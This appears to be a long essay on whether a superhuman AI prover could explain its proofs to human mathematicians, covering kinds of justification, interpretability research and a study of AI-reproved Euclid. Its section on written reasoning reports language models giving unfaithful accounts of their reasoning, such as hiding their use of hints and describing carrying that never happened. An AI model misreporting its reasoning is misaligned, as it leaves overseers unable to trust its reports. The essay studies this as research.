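# Whether a superhuman mathematical reasoner could justify its proofs to human mathematicians

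## The question and the argument behind it

A mathematical proof derives a statement, the theorem, step by step from things mathematicians already accept. For most of history, the people who found proofs had much the same training as the people who read them, and a mathematician with a proof could usually explain it to a colleague, given time. Computer programs now find proofs too. In April 2026, the logician Jeremy Avigad reported in *Mathematical Understanding* that such systems were producing new mathematical results with only modest help from their users. Some of them reach their results by reasoning that no person would use. If such a system came to outdo every human mathematician, could it justify its proofs to them? The answer depends on what "justify" means, and people wanted several different things from a proof long before computers existed.

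### One theorem, two proofs

Add up the odd numbers from 1 and the running totals are 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, all of them perfect squares. The theorem is that this never stops:

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n²

One proof uses mathematical induction, which establishes a claim about every whole number by showing that it holds for 1 and that if it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. For n = 1 the claim is 1 = 1². If the first k odd numbers add up to k², then adding the next one, 2k + 1, gives k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)². So the claim holds for k + 1 too, and therefore for every n.

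The other proof is a picture. Start with a single cell and wrap L-shaped borders around it. Each number below marks the border to which its cell belongs:

```
4 4 4 4
3 3 3 4
2 2 3 4
1 2 3 4
```

The borders contain 1, 3, 5 and 7 cells. Enlarging a k-by-k square takes k cells along the top, k down the side and one for the corner, which makes 2k + 1, the next odd number. So n borders fill an n-by-n square.

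Both proofs establish the theorem equally well, and they have the same structure, since adding a border to the square is the algebraic step k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)². But most readers can do more with the picture. Checking the induction shows them that the formula holds but not where n² came from, because the method needs the answer in advance. With the picture, they could have found the formula themselves, and they can extend the idea to cubes. A shell around a k-by-k-by-k cube takes 3k² + 3k + 1 small cubes, so 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 4³.

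The qualifier "most readers" matters because a reader fluent in algebra will notice that 2k + 1 is the difference between consecutive squares, see that the sum telescopes, and perhaps find the picture quaint.

Avigad has a pair of proofs in which the one that explains more also demands more of the reader. The numbers 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are sums of two squares, and so is their product, 65, in two ways: 7² + 4² and 8² + 1². The product of two such sums is always another. School algebra proves it by rearrangement:

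(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Avigad remarks that this leaves the result "mysterious". His second proof uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. Multiplying a + bi by its conjugate, a − bi, gives its norm, a² + b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Multiplying 2 + i (norm 5) by 3 + 2i (norm 13) therefore gives a number with norm 65, namely 4 + 7i, so 65 = 4² + 7². Replacing 3 + 2i with its conjugate, 3 − 2i, gives 8 − i, and so the other way of writing 65 as a sum of two squares, 8² + 1². A reader who has never met complex numbers gets nothing from this proof and is better off with the algebra.

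### Four meanings of "justify"

A system could do well at one kind of justification and badly at another. Some kinds also depend more than others on a *listener model*, the explainer's picture of what the listener knows, finds obvious and can hold in mind.

*Certification* means showing that a theorem is true by a check that does not require anyone to follow the ideas. It usually relies on a formal proof, which spells out every step in enough detail for a program such as Lean to check it against fixed rules. According to Hamami's *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* (2019), it is almost an orthodoxy among mathematicians that an ordinary proof is rigorous exactly when someone could routinely translate it into a formal one. Certification needs no model of the listener, because the rules are the same for everyone.

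*Conviction* means bringing a listener to believe the theorem for good reasons, whether or not the listener sees why it is true. The number theorist Andrew Granville, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact* (2023), called persuading the reader the main point of a proof. The article opens with a failure to persuade. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki claimed a proof of the abc conjecture, a major open question about how addition and multiplication interact. It ran to more than 500 pages of new definitions and notation that almost nobody could follow. Years later two mathematicians translated large parts of it into more familiar terms and pointed to a gap that one of them considered unfixable. Mochizuki answered that they had failed to understand his work. There was little to argue about until these readers had done the translation. Conviction needs a listener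 model, but a simple one is enough if it covers which steps the person can check and which facts they already accept.

*Explanation* means enabling a listener to see why the theorem is true and to use the ideas elsewhere. To do this, the explainer needs the full model of the listener, including what the listener would find natural or surprising. In *Mathematical Explanation and Understanding*, D'Alessandro and Lehet (2022) define a piece of mathematics as explanatory because it gives rise to the right kind of understanding. Even if one instead treats explanatory power as a property of the proof itself, like its length, someone still has to choose a proof that this listener can understand.

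A *report of reasoning* describes how the reasoner reached the result, and it is faithful if it matches that process. Published mathematics seldom contains one. Granville recalls that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a certain function, appeared in an 1859 paper as if out of nowhere, and that for 70 years people cited it to show what pure thought could do. Then Carl Siegel found Riemann's scratch notes, which contained pages of calculated zeros. A faithful report requires access to the process but no model of the listener. It may also explain very little, since if a program found its key step by trying ten thousand candidates, a faithful report would consist of those ten thousand candidates.

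### What it takes to understand a proof

Explanation aims at understanding, and understanding a proof requires more than checking it. Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that most people who have verified every step still want to know why the steps come in that order, and that until they know, the steps seem "engendered by caprice". Philosophers have recently tried to turn this observation into a theory.

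Avigad proposes that understanding a piece of mathematics means having certain abilities. A teacher who is asked what it means for a student to understand complex analysis will probably describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can state and apply. Understanding a proof likewise includes being able to justify each inference and to find the proof and others like it. Avigad deliberately sets aside how a brain or a program produces these abilities. Recognising a question in number theory as a special case of a general result in algebra may be enough to settle it, however the recognition comes about.

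Treating understanding as a matter of abilities is useful for judging machines as explainers. A person and a program can understand the same proof through quite different internal processes, and one can test an explanation by checking what it enables the listener to do. The account is somewhat vague, since no fixed list of abilities defines understanding. Avigad accepts this because ordinary talk about mathematical concepts is just as open-ended.

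Hamami and Morris (2024), in *Understanding in mathematics*, describe how a reader reaches that state. They argue that a proof has a plan behind it, which they define as an ordered tree. The root is the intention to prove the theorem. An intention too large to carry out directly branches into a subplan of smaller ones, and the tips of the branches are single inferences. A reader understands the proof if and only if she has rationally reconstructed this plan, which means recovering the tree and reproducing, by her own reasoning, each decision to split a task in just that way. The induction on odd numbers has a plain tree (the case n = 1, the step from k to k + 1, the conclusion) which any student can recover. The decisions are hard to reproduce, since nothing in the proof gives a reason for trying n².

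Their main example is a proof that is easy to check and puzzling all the same. It concerns finite groups. A group is a collection of elements with an associative multiplication, an identity element 1, and an inverse for every element. Cauchy's theorem, in the version that James McKay proved in 1959, states that if a group has n elements and a prime p divides n, then the number of solutions of xᵖ = 1 in the group is a multiple of p. McKay's proof takes a few lines:

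1. List all sequences of p elements whose product is 1. There are nᵖ⁻¹ of them, because the first p − 1 elements are free and the last has to be the inverse of their product.
2. Moving the first element of such a sequence to the end leaves the product equal to 1. Put two sequences in the same family if moves of this kind turn one into the other.
3. If all the elements in a sequence are equal, its family has one member, and the repeated element is a solution of xᵖ = 1. Otherwise, because p is prime, the family has exactly p members.
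4. So nᵖ⁻¹ = r + sp, where r is the number of solutions and s the number of larger families. Since p divides nᵖ⁻¹ and sp, it divides r.

A reader can verify every line of this proof and still wonder why anyone would list those sequences, or rotate them. Hamami and Morris attribute this to a decision that the reader cannot reproduce, and they find the missing explanation in McKay's own introduction, which deals with p = 2. In the group's multiplication table, the identity appears once in each row. Away from the diagonal it appears in pairs, because ab = 1 implies ba = 1. So if the number of rows is even, the number of identities on the diagonal is also even, and these correspond to the solutions of x² = 1. The general proof replaces pairs with sequences of length p, and swapping with rotation, so it no longer looks arbitrary to a reader who has seen this case. A proof checker doesn't need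 the introduction, because it adds no logical step.

Hamami and Morris regard their account as compatible with Avigad's, since one describes how a reader comes to understand a proof and the other describes the resulting state. Their account has the advantage that the plan is a tree, so one can point to the branch where the reader got lost.

Hamami and Morris also consider proofs that no human planned. A reader tries to understand a proof as if a rational planner had produced it, and can succeed even if nobody planned it. Some of Euler's and Gauss's arguments in number theory anticipated group theory, and later mathematicians could give those arguments plans that Euler and Gauss could not have thought of. So whoever explains a proof need not be the one who found it. Hamami and Morris also imagine an artificial intelligence that has learned from many human proofs, and think it fair to expect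 human-like planning from it. There is less reason to expect this from a system like Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Avigad describes as having learned to build formal proofs by trial and error, with Lean rather than a human judge signalling success.

### Why mathematicians want more than truth

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston argued that mathematicians advance human understanding, and that counting theorems fails to measure this. He cited the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof was controversial because it relied on a massive computer calculation. Thurston thought that few people seriously doubted the result, but that they wanted to understand it and the calculation did not help them.

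Thurston's own career offers a rough comparison. He first worked on the theory of foliations, where he proved dramatic theorems quickly and wrote them up in a conventional style that only readers with the right background could follow. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field, although plenty of interesting questions remained. When he moved on to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he concentrated on conveying his ways of thinking, sent notes to about 1,200 people, and was slow to publish proofs, and that field thrived. Two cases recalled by one participant are weak evidence, and Thurston himself gave a second cause for the contrast, which was that he had left too little credit for others to earn in foliations.

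The three-dimensional work is also a human precedent for the trouble a machine might have explaining its proofs. Thurston had taught himself a good deal of mathematics and thought in mental models that most colleagues did not share. He reported a "huge expansion factor" between an idea in his head and what he had to say to convey it. At a workshop at Bowdoin in 1980, he could explain parts of his main proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to follow. For other parts it was the reverse, and for many parts nobody there had the background to understand them in less than an hour. Readers who admired his notes would tell him that their seminar had spent three weeks filling in the details of one section.

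Thurston's testimony may not hold for mathematicians in general. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he was defending his own work, which readers often forget. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used that work as an example in an attack on speculative mathematics. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn (1994) answered that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be very careful about extrapolating from his own experience to the needs of others. Hanna and Larvor (2020), in *As Thurston Says*, object more broadly to drawing general conclusions from quotations by famous mathematicians, whose opinions about proof they find diverse and unstable.

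Thurston himself conceded that people sometimes want an accepted result simply so that they can quote it. His colleagues quickly began to use his theorem because they trusted expert opinion and his record, long before many of them had worked through the harder parts. So mathematicians sometimes want only certification and conviction. They also want explanation, and that demand seems strongest among people who want to prove the next theorem.

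### The argument in steps

If mathematicians want explanations, and explanation depends on the listener, then being good at proving theorems may not be enough to explain the proofs to them. Each step of this argument is listed below, followed in brackets by the part of the discussion that tests it.

1. A system can match or exceed human mathematicians at finding proofs while reasoning differently from them. (*How machine reasoning about mathematics differs from human reasoning*)
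2. Such a system can certify its theorems, and perhaps convince people of them, without anyone's following its reasoning. Explanation is a further task. (*Machine-checked proof as justification without explanation*; *Convincing a weaker listener through questions*)
3. Explaining a proof takes ability beyond what finding it took. (*Why explaining takes more than proving*)
4. Explaining takes a listener model. (*Why explaining takes more than proving*)
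5. Explaining takes a way to translate the system's reasoning into the listener's concepts. (*Translating machine reasoning into human concepts*)
6. So a system that is merely as good as a human at proof, but different, may be unable to explain itself. (*What mathematicians have learned from the AI proofs of 2026*)
7. Greater ability may help to bridge the gap, and may also widen it, because a stronger system can reach proofs further from anything people know. (*Whether some proofs are beyond any human reader*)

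The first step has a small, well-described example. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, Akshay Venkatesh compared his own solution of a number-theory problem about two unknown whole numbers, a and b, with AlphaProof's. He worked with one prime number at a time, as number theorists habitually do because familiar operations such as division still work there, and this led him to the quantity ab + 1. AlphaProof went to ab + 1 directly, and Venkatesh does not know why. He adds that a trained number theorist can move between the two solutions without much trouble. The example therefore supports the claim that AlphaProof reasons differently, but gives no sign that its reasoning is beyond human understanding.

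The argument depends mostly on steps 3 to 5, which can look odd at first because people who find proofs can nearly always explain them to somebody. They can do so partly because a human prover already has much of what an explainer needs. McKay presented his proof as a generalisation of what he had noticed in the multiplication table, so describing how he found it also explained it. A mathematician can also use what she finds obvious as a first guess at what a colleague will find obvious. A reasoner that works differently can rely on neither. A faithful report of its reasoning may explain nothing, and its own sense of the obvious is a poor guide, so it has to construct a second route to the theorem, one that a person could have planned. Thurston lost part of the same advantage by educating himself, which suggests that the difficulty comes in degrees and can affect people too.

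Even for one person, the form of an idea that works for thinking may not work for explaining it to others. Venkatesh and his co-authors worked out a large part of a theory of "hyperspherical varieties" using only examples, some operations on them and a list of properties. The five axioms that now define the term came later, and Venkatesh finds them less intuitive but far easier to communicate.

Researchers already disagree openly about how much translating proofs would help. Some are building tools for autoformalisation, the automatic conversion of ordinary proofs into formal ones. Physics World reports that François Charton thinks a program could also turn a Lean proof back into a sketch, lemmas or prose, while David Bessis expects people to learn very little from autoformalisation. McKay's proof suggests some caution about translating formal proofs back into prose, because it was in plain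 mathematical English from the start and readers still needed the multiplication table.

The argument fails if a system meets the three requirements in the course of becoming skilled at proof, and it might. Large language models learn from the mathematical literature, which people wrote for other people, so they may also pick up human concepts and a fair idea of what readers find obvious. Step 6 is also about a system explaining *itself*. As the Euler and Gauss cases show, the explanation can come from elsewhere, whether from a human specialist or a second program, and it would be just as good for a mathematician who only wants to understand the theorem.

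Step 7 is the most speculative. Venkatesh thinks it possible that machine reasoning will change the concepts of mathematics so much that mathematicians of today and of the near future would barely understand each other without great effort. Algebra went through several such changes in the twentieth century, and mathematicians made the effort, re-proving old theorems in the new language when they needed them. The proofs they translated were short enough for people to read, but a machine's proof may have no version in human concepts that is short enough. In that case, a better explainer would not help.

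## How machine reasoning about mathematics differs from human reasoning

The first step of the argument, on which every later step depends, is that a capable system can find proofs by reasoning differently from people. The difference could lie in the program's internal computation, in how it searches for a proof, or in the finished proof, and one kind of difference does not guarantee another. A program whose internal computation is very unlike human reasoning may still write a proof that could have come from a textbook. That proof is no harder to explain than a colleague's to a mathematician who only wants to understand the theorem, but one who wants a faithful report of how the program reached it still has to understand the internal computation.

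### Addition on a dial

The clearest example of an unfamiliar internal process comes from a neural network that only adds. A neural network is a program controlled by a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are correct. Nobody writes a method into the network, so finding out what method it uses means working it out from the weights. Neel Nanda and colleagues did this in 2023 for a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, which they had trained to add modulo 113. In this kind of addition, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37 (150 − 113).

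A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network instead treats each number as an angle on a dial with 113 marks. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many marks the pointer moves when a goes up by 1. The network holds the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them by identities from school trigonometry:

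cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

This gives the position of a + b on the dial, and passing 113 takes care of itself, because a pointer that has gone all the way round is back where it started. The network then scores every possible answer c with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

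The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. The network adds the scores from a few frequencies and outputs the c with the highest total.

It needs several frequencies because at any single one, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right answer. Suppose the right answer is 37 and the candidate is 45, an error of 8. At frequency 14, that error moves the pointer 112 marks around the 113-mark dial, one short of a full turn, so 45 scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. At frequency 35, it moves the pointer 280 marks, which is two full turns plus 54 marks. That leaves the pointer almost opposite its starting point, and 45 scores about −0.99. The two scores for 45 add up to close to 0, while the right answer's add up to 2.

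Nanda and colleagues tested their account by removing frequencies from the network. Its answers went wrong without the frequencies it relied on, but it kept working when they removed others. Hardly anyone would choose to add this way, but anyone who remembers the trigonometric identities can follow the method once it has been found. So humans can sometimes understand a process very unlike their own. This was a favourable case, though, because the network was tiny and the researchers already knew the answers to its task. Even then, they had to do all the explaining themselves.

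Large language models seem to do something similar. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines position around a circle with position along a line. They propose that the models add by rotating, as the small network does. *A geometric calculator*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, describes an addition module that solves several small problems in parallel. For 6 + 8, it computes the sum modulo 2, 5 and 10, each on its own circle, and gets 0, 4 and 4. The text that language models learn from includes plenty of school arithmetic with columns and carried digits, so learning from human writing evidently does not ensure that a model will compute the way the writers did.

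### Adding 36 and 59

Unlike Nanda's network, a language model can answer questions about its own arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, as it added 36 and 59. One process estimated the sum at about 92, while a parallel process used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the answer ended in 5. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

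That answer is an excellent explanation of the sum, because it is correct, a child can check it, and its method works for any two numbers, but it is false as a report of the model's reasoning, which involved no carrying. A faithful report would be "near 92 and ending in 5", which doesn't specify how near. If the sum must lie between 88 and 97 inclusive, it can only be 95, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. But somebody would have to prove those bounds, since the network's rough estimate doesn't guarantee them.

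Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations but had to develop its own method of calculating. If so, a system can learn to give human explanations without using human methods. This helps mathematicians who want to understand a theorem, because a system that works in an unfamiliar way can still explain the proof in familiar terms, but it also makes the system's explanations a less reliable guide to how it reached its results.

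People don't always report their own thinking accurately either. Poincaré recalled that a key idea about a class of functions came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, though nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led to it. He could prove the result afterwards but could not say how he had found it.

### What a model can put into words

The arithmetic example raises the question of whether a model's reports are connected to its internal states at all. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that some are. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how much nudging a model's internal activity in a particular direction would raise the chance of the model producing each word in its vocabulary, either then or later. These estimates are averaged over a thousand texts. The method identifies internal patterns that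 the model could put into words, including those it never does.

In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer". They swapped the patterns for soccer and rugby, left everything else unchanged, and the model named rugby. So in this case the model's report depended on the internal state it was supposed to describe.

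The researchers then split the model's full internal pattern for a concept into the part that the lens could read and the rest. The readable part accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance but had nearly all the influence on what the model reported. When they swapped one concept for another in that part alone, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest had this effect in 5% of trials, and the effect disappeared when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the readable part.

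The result shows that a model can use information that is not available for it to report. It does not show that more than 90% of a model's thinking is impossible to put into words. The concepts in these experiments were ordinary ones like soccer, and the unreadable part of a pattern may hold grammatical details, associations, or the same information in another form. In another experiment, the model correctly continued a passage with an adjective while the lens showed no trace of the word "adjective". When the model was asked for the part of speech, the word appeared in the readout for the same passage. A model might similarly use a mathematical property throughout a calculation but have it available to report only if someone asks the right question.

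The researchers also observed a model doing mathematics silently. They told it to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" across successive layers of the network, and none of this appeared in the copied text. The lens is limited for harder mathematics because, in its basic form, it can find only concepts that correspond to a single unit of the model's vocabulary, and many mathematical concepts take several words to name.

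Anthropic studied its own models here, so outside scrutiny has some value. Dehaene and Naccache's theory of how the brain makes information available for speech and deliberate thought inspired the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that they questioned one of the researchers over several rounds in May and June 2026, and that Anthropic's report changed partly in response.

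### Whether written reasoning stays readable

A model cannot solve a long problem without writing out some of the steps. Current systems write this working before they answer, and because a language model computes each new word from the words before it, the working is part of how it reaches the answer. The working is therefore better evidence of how the model reached a result than an explanation it gives afterwards. But it is useful to a reader only if it stays readable and shows what determined the answer.

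Training that rewards only correct answers can make a model's written reasoning harder to read. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model called R1-Zero on mathematics and other problems with checkable answers, without first showing it examples of good written reasoning. The model's results on a school mathematics competition improved greatly, but its reasoning became hard to read and mixed languages. For the successor, R1, DeepSeek added readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language, and reported that the language reward slightly reduced accuracy.

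A model's written reasoning can also read well but leave out what led to the answer. *Tracing the thoughts* describes a case in which a prompt included a hint about the answer to a calculation. The model started with the hinted number and then produced steps that led to it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured a related failing. They put hints in test questions and counted how often models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and test questions with hints are a special case. A prover working on an open problem has no answer to copy, and it can't skip the steps of a long proof as easily as those of a multiple-choice question.

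A model's written working gives a mathematician useful but limited evidence. If it contains a valid proof, the proof can be certified whether or not the model's computation followed the same steps. The working is less reliable as evidence of why the model tried a particular construction, because the model may have written a seemingly honest explanation to fit a choice it had already made.

### Searching where people don't look

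A machine's working can be too long to read even when it is perfectly candid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a run that Anthropic reported in August 2026, in which an employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to it. The model did not prove the hypothesis but proved a related partial result. It generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty copies or helpers, and wrote about 31 million tokens, or roughly 23 million words, which is about forty times the length of *War and Peace*. Human mathematicians then read and condensed the argument.

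Mathematicians search too, but they can make far fewer attempts, so they rely on a sense of which ideas are promising. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who surveyed the machines' successes in August 2026 and found that most were counterexamples, such as the one an OpenAI model used to disprove the unit distance conjecture in May. He credited these successes to the machines' "wide knowledge and the ability to explore many paths" that people would have judged unlikely to succeed.

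On this account, a machine may get a surprising result from familiar ideas because it follows them where an expert would have given up. A May 2026 feature in Nature gives an example that goes a little further. An amateur had used an AI tool to solve number 1196 in a collection of problems by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The strategy surprised specialists, and the feature contrasts it with other AI solutions in this respect. The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman compared it to a chess opening that nobody had thought of because of "human aesthetics and convention". Experts could recognise the strategy as good when they saw it, but they had not considered it before.

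McKay had an observation to pass on with his multiplication table, but a program that chose an idea because 600 others had done worse has none. Someone can still supply one afterwards, which may be fairly easy for a proof built from familiar ideas.

### Euclid's *Elements*, proved again

One can measure whether machines also write different proofs, at least for elementary mathematics. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three language models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek treatise that builds geometry and number theory from a few starting assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, the model received the statement, but not Euclid's proof, and a list of the definitions, postulates, common notions (general truths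 such as "the whole is greater than the part") and earlier propositions it could cite. It had to list everything it used, and the researchers compared that list with the references in Thomas Heath's English translation.

Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between two lists as the number of items on both divided by the number on at least one. It averaged about 0.68 between two runs of Opus and about 0.37 between a run and Heath's Euclid. Comparisons across the different models showed the same pattern.

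Some of that gap is due to the length of the lists. Heath's version has 1,889 references, and Opus averaged about 3,575. Even if Opus had cited everything in Heath's version, the similarity would have been only about 0.53 on a typical proposition. The models were also told to record everything, while Heath leaves many uses of the common notions implicit.

A separate AI judge compared the arguments themselves, and two human experts reviewed every proof that it had marked as faulty and a sample of those it had marked as taking a different route. Opus made errors in roughly 2% of its proofs, which the researchers had it redo. Most of the remaining proofs followed Euclid's route:

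| Proofs by | Same references as Euclid | Same route, finer or coarser steps | Different route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (three runs) | 4.6% | 68.2% | 27.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.0% | 86.7% | 7.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.9% | 63.4% | 34.6% |

Fable and Astra are both newer and more capable than Opus, and the judge detected no errors in their proofs. Fable's proofs were closer to Euclid's than Opus's were, while Astra's were further away, so greater ability did not by itself make the proofs stranger.

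Where the proofs differ, the models tend to do what Li and colleagues call "building from the ground up". About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of Euclid's. Even when the models cited propositions, they tended to cite earlier ones. In the proofs that took a different route, nearly half of the references that only the model used were ones that Euclid's own references depended on. So the model often used the same underlying material as Euclid but rederived part of it where he cited a finished theorem. Telling Astra to prefer established propositions made almost no difference.

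Li and colleagues suspect that such proofs are harder to read because the reader has to keep track of more steps and more connections between them. They did not test this on readers, and one of their own examples suggests that it won't always hold. In modern notation, Proposition 18 of Book V is that if a : b = c : d, then (a + b) : b = (c + d) : d. Euclid proves it by contradiction from three earlier propositions. The AI proof cites none of them and goes back to the definition of equal ratios, under which a : b equals c : d if, for all whole numbers m and n, ma is greater than, equal to or less than nb exactly when mc is respectively greater than, equal to or less than nd.

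To compare the new ratios directly from the definition, we compare m(a + b) with nb for arbitrary m and n.

1. If m is at least n, then m(a + b) is greater than nb, because mb alone is already as large as nb. For the same reason m(c + d) is greater than nd.
2. If m is less than n, take mb away from both sides. Comparing m(a + b) with nb is then the same as comparing ma with (n − m)b. By the same subtraction, comparing m(c + d) with nd is the same as comparing mc with (n − m)d. Since a : b = c : d, these two comparisons come out the same way.

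This proof is short and shows why the result holds. It also avoids a weakness in Euclid's proof, which assumes without argument that a magnitude in the required ratio exists. A reader may well prefer it. Going back to definitions would be much less attractive in a longer proof, where every cited theorem might expand into pages of detail. The study found that Opus took a different route from Euclid more often as his proofs got longer, from about 10% of the time among his shortest proofs to 69% among his longest.

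The comparison includes only one human, Euclid. Nobody asked two mathematicians to reprove the *Elements* independently, so their proofs might resemble each other's and Euclid's no more than the models' proofs do. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that elementary geometry may be a poor guide to modern research. The *Elements* is among the most widely reproduced books in the history of mathematics, so the training data of all three models probably included Euclid's proofs. This makes it more striking that the models' proofs still differed from his in a consistent way.

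### Inherited concepts and concepts with no human name

The Euclid results also support the opposite view, that a system trained on human mathematics may reason with human concepts, even if it does arithmetic using positions on a circle. Language models learn mathematics from definitions, theorems and proofs that people wrote for one another. The models reproved Euclid's results largely as he did, and the Jacobian lens finds a stream of human words inside them. If they do reason with human concepts, their reasoning may need very little translation.

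*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) points out a bias in the evidence that models share human concepts. Researchers usually start from a human concept, such as truthfulness or grammatical number, and look for it inside a model. They find a good deal of overlap, but with this method they could hardly find anything else. The paper proposes that models may also use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. It separates this possibility from weaker senses in which a machine might be alien, such as having ideas that people would have been unlikely to think of but can understand once they see them. The solution of Erdős problem 1196 seems to be an example of this weaker sense.

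Pierucci and colleagues' formal argument compares two kinds of infinity. All finite descriptions can be listed from shortest to longest, so there are only as many of them as there are whole numbers. If a model could be in infinitely many internal states, the possible properties of those states would form a larger infinity, too large to list, so some properties would have no finite description. This is correct, but it tells us little about actual models. By the same reasoning, most sets of whole numbers have no finite description, yet arithmetic works well enough without them. A real computer also has only finitely many states, so every property of those states has a finite description, though perhaps one far too long to be useful. Pierucci and colleagues accept that experiments are needed to determine whether trained models really use properties that cannot be described.

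Identifying a pattern inside a network is different from interpreting it. Researchers can locate a pattern, measure when it is active and show what happens when they change it, all without knowing what it means. If Nanda and colleagues had lived before trigonometry, they could still have found the repeating waves in their network, deleted them and watched it fail at addition. But they would have needed new mathematics to explain why waves have anything to do with sums. Nobody has yet shown that a language model proves theorems using a concept that human mathematics lacks. How far machine reasoning can be translated for humans also depends on whether different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts.

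### Sarnak's AlphaZero Test

When machines learn from human mathematics, it is hard to tell how much of their reasoning comes from it. The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed a test that removes this influence. He would give a prover no outside data or theory, present it with the Ramanujan conjecture as Ramanujan stated it, and ask whether the conjecture is true. The test is named after AlphaZero, a program that was given the rules of chess but no record of human games, and learned by playing against itself. Gamburd, a mathematician whose essay is strongly critical of the AI companies, reports that Sarnak first described the test in a lecture in January 2025 and returned to it in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in August 2026.

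The choice of problem is apt, because it takes little mathematics to state. Multiply out the endless product

x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴…

and the result begins x − 24x² + 252x³ − 1472x⁴ + 4830x⁵. Ramanujan conjectured in 1916 that for every prime number p, the coefficient of xᵖ, ignoring its sign, is at most 2p^(11/2). For p = 2 the limit is about 90 and the coefficient is 24. For p = 3 the limit is about 842 and the coefficient is 252. A program could check thousands of cases in no time. The proof, which Pierre Deligne completed in 1974, rests on a large body of algebraic geometry that others had spent decades building, and nothing in the statement hints at it.

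Sarnak regards theories as what lets mathematicians understand and communicate proofs. He expects a machine prover to fail at most theorems whose known proofs rely on such theories. He thinks machines will extend existing theories, much as the chess program Stockfish extended what people already knew about chess. Gamburd considers OpenAI's September 2026 Navier–Stokes proof an extension of this kind, because the run started from the published work of mathematicians who had been working on the same problem.

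To pass, a system would have to settle the conjecture with a proof that a checker accepts, starting from only the axioms and rules of logic and the definitions needed to state the problem. AlphaZero had the rules of chess, so it seems fair to allow the rules of proof. The system could not use a library of formal theorems, because such a library is full of human theory. A language model trained on textbooks can't take the test, however well it proves theorems. Even AlphaProof, which learned largely by trial and error, practised on problems people had written.

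Passing the test would show that a machine can do deep mathematics without human help, but someone would have to read the proof to tell whether the machine had reasoned differently from humans. The system might have invented something that an expert in Deligne's methods would recognise, which would suggest that the problem itself leads any capable reasoner to similar ideas. It might also have found a long, correct argument with no theory that anyone could discern. Sarnak thinks the effect on mathematics would be dramatic in that case, because people would know that statements they cared about were true without understanding why.

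## Machine-checked proof as justification without explanation

A proof checker could certify a proof of the Ramanujan conjecture that had no discernible theory behind it as readily as any other proof, because it applies the same fixed rules to every proof, however strange the reasoning that produced it. But it certifies something narrower than the phrase "checked in Lean" suggests.

### Two even numbers in Lean

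Lean is a programming language in which people write both mathematical statements and proofs of them. This short file proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k : Nat, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
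```

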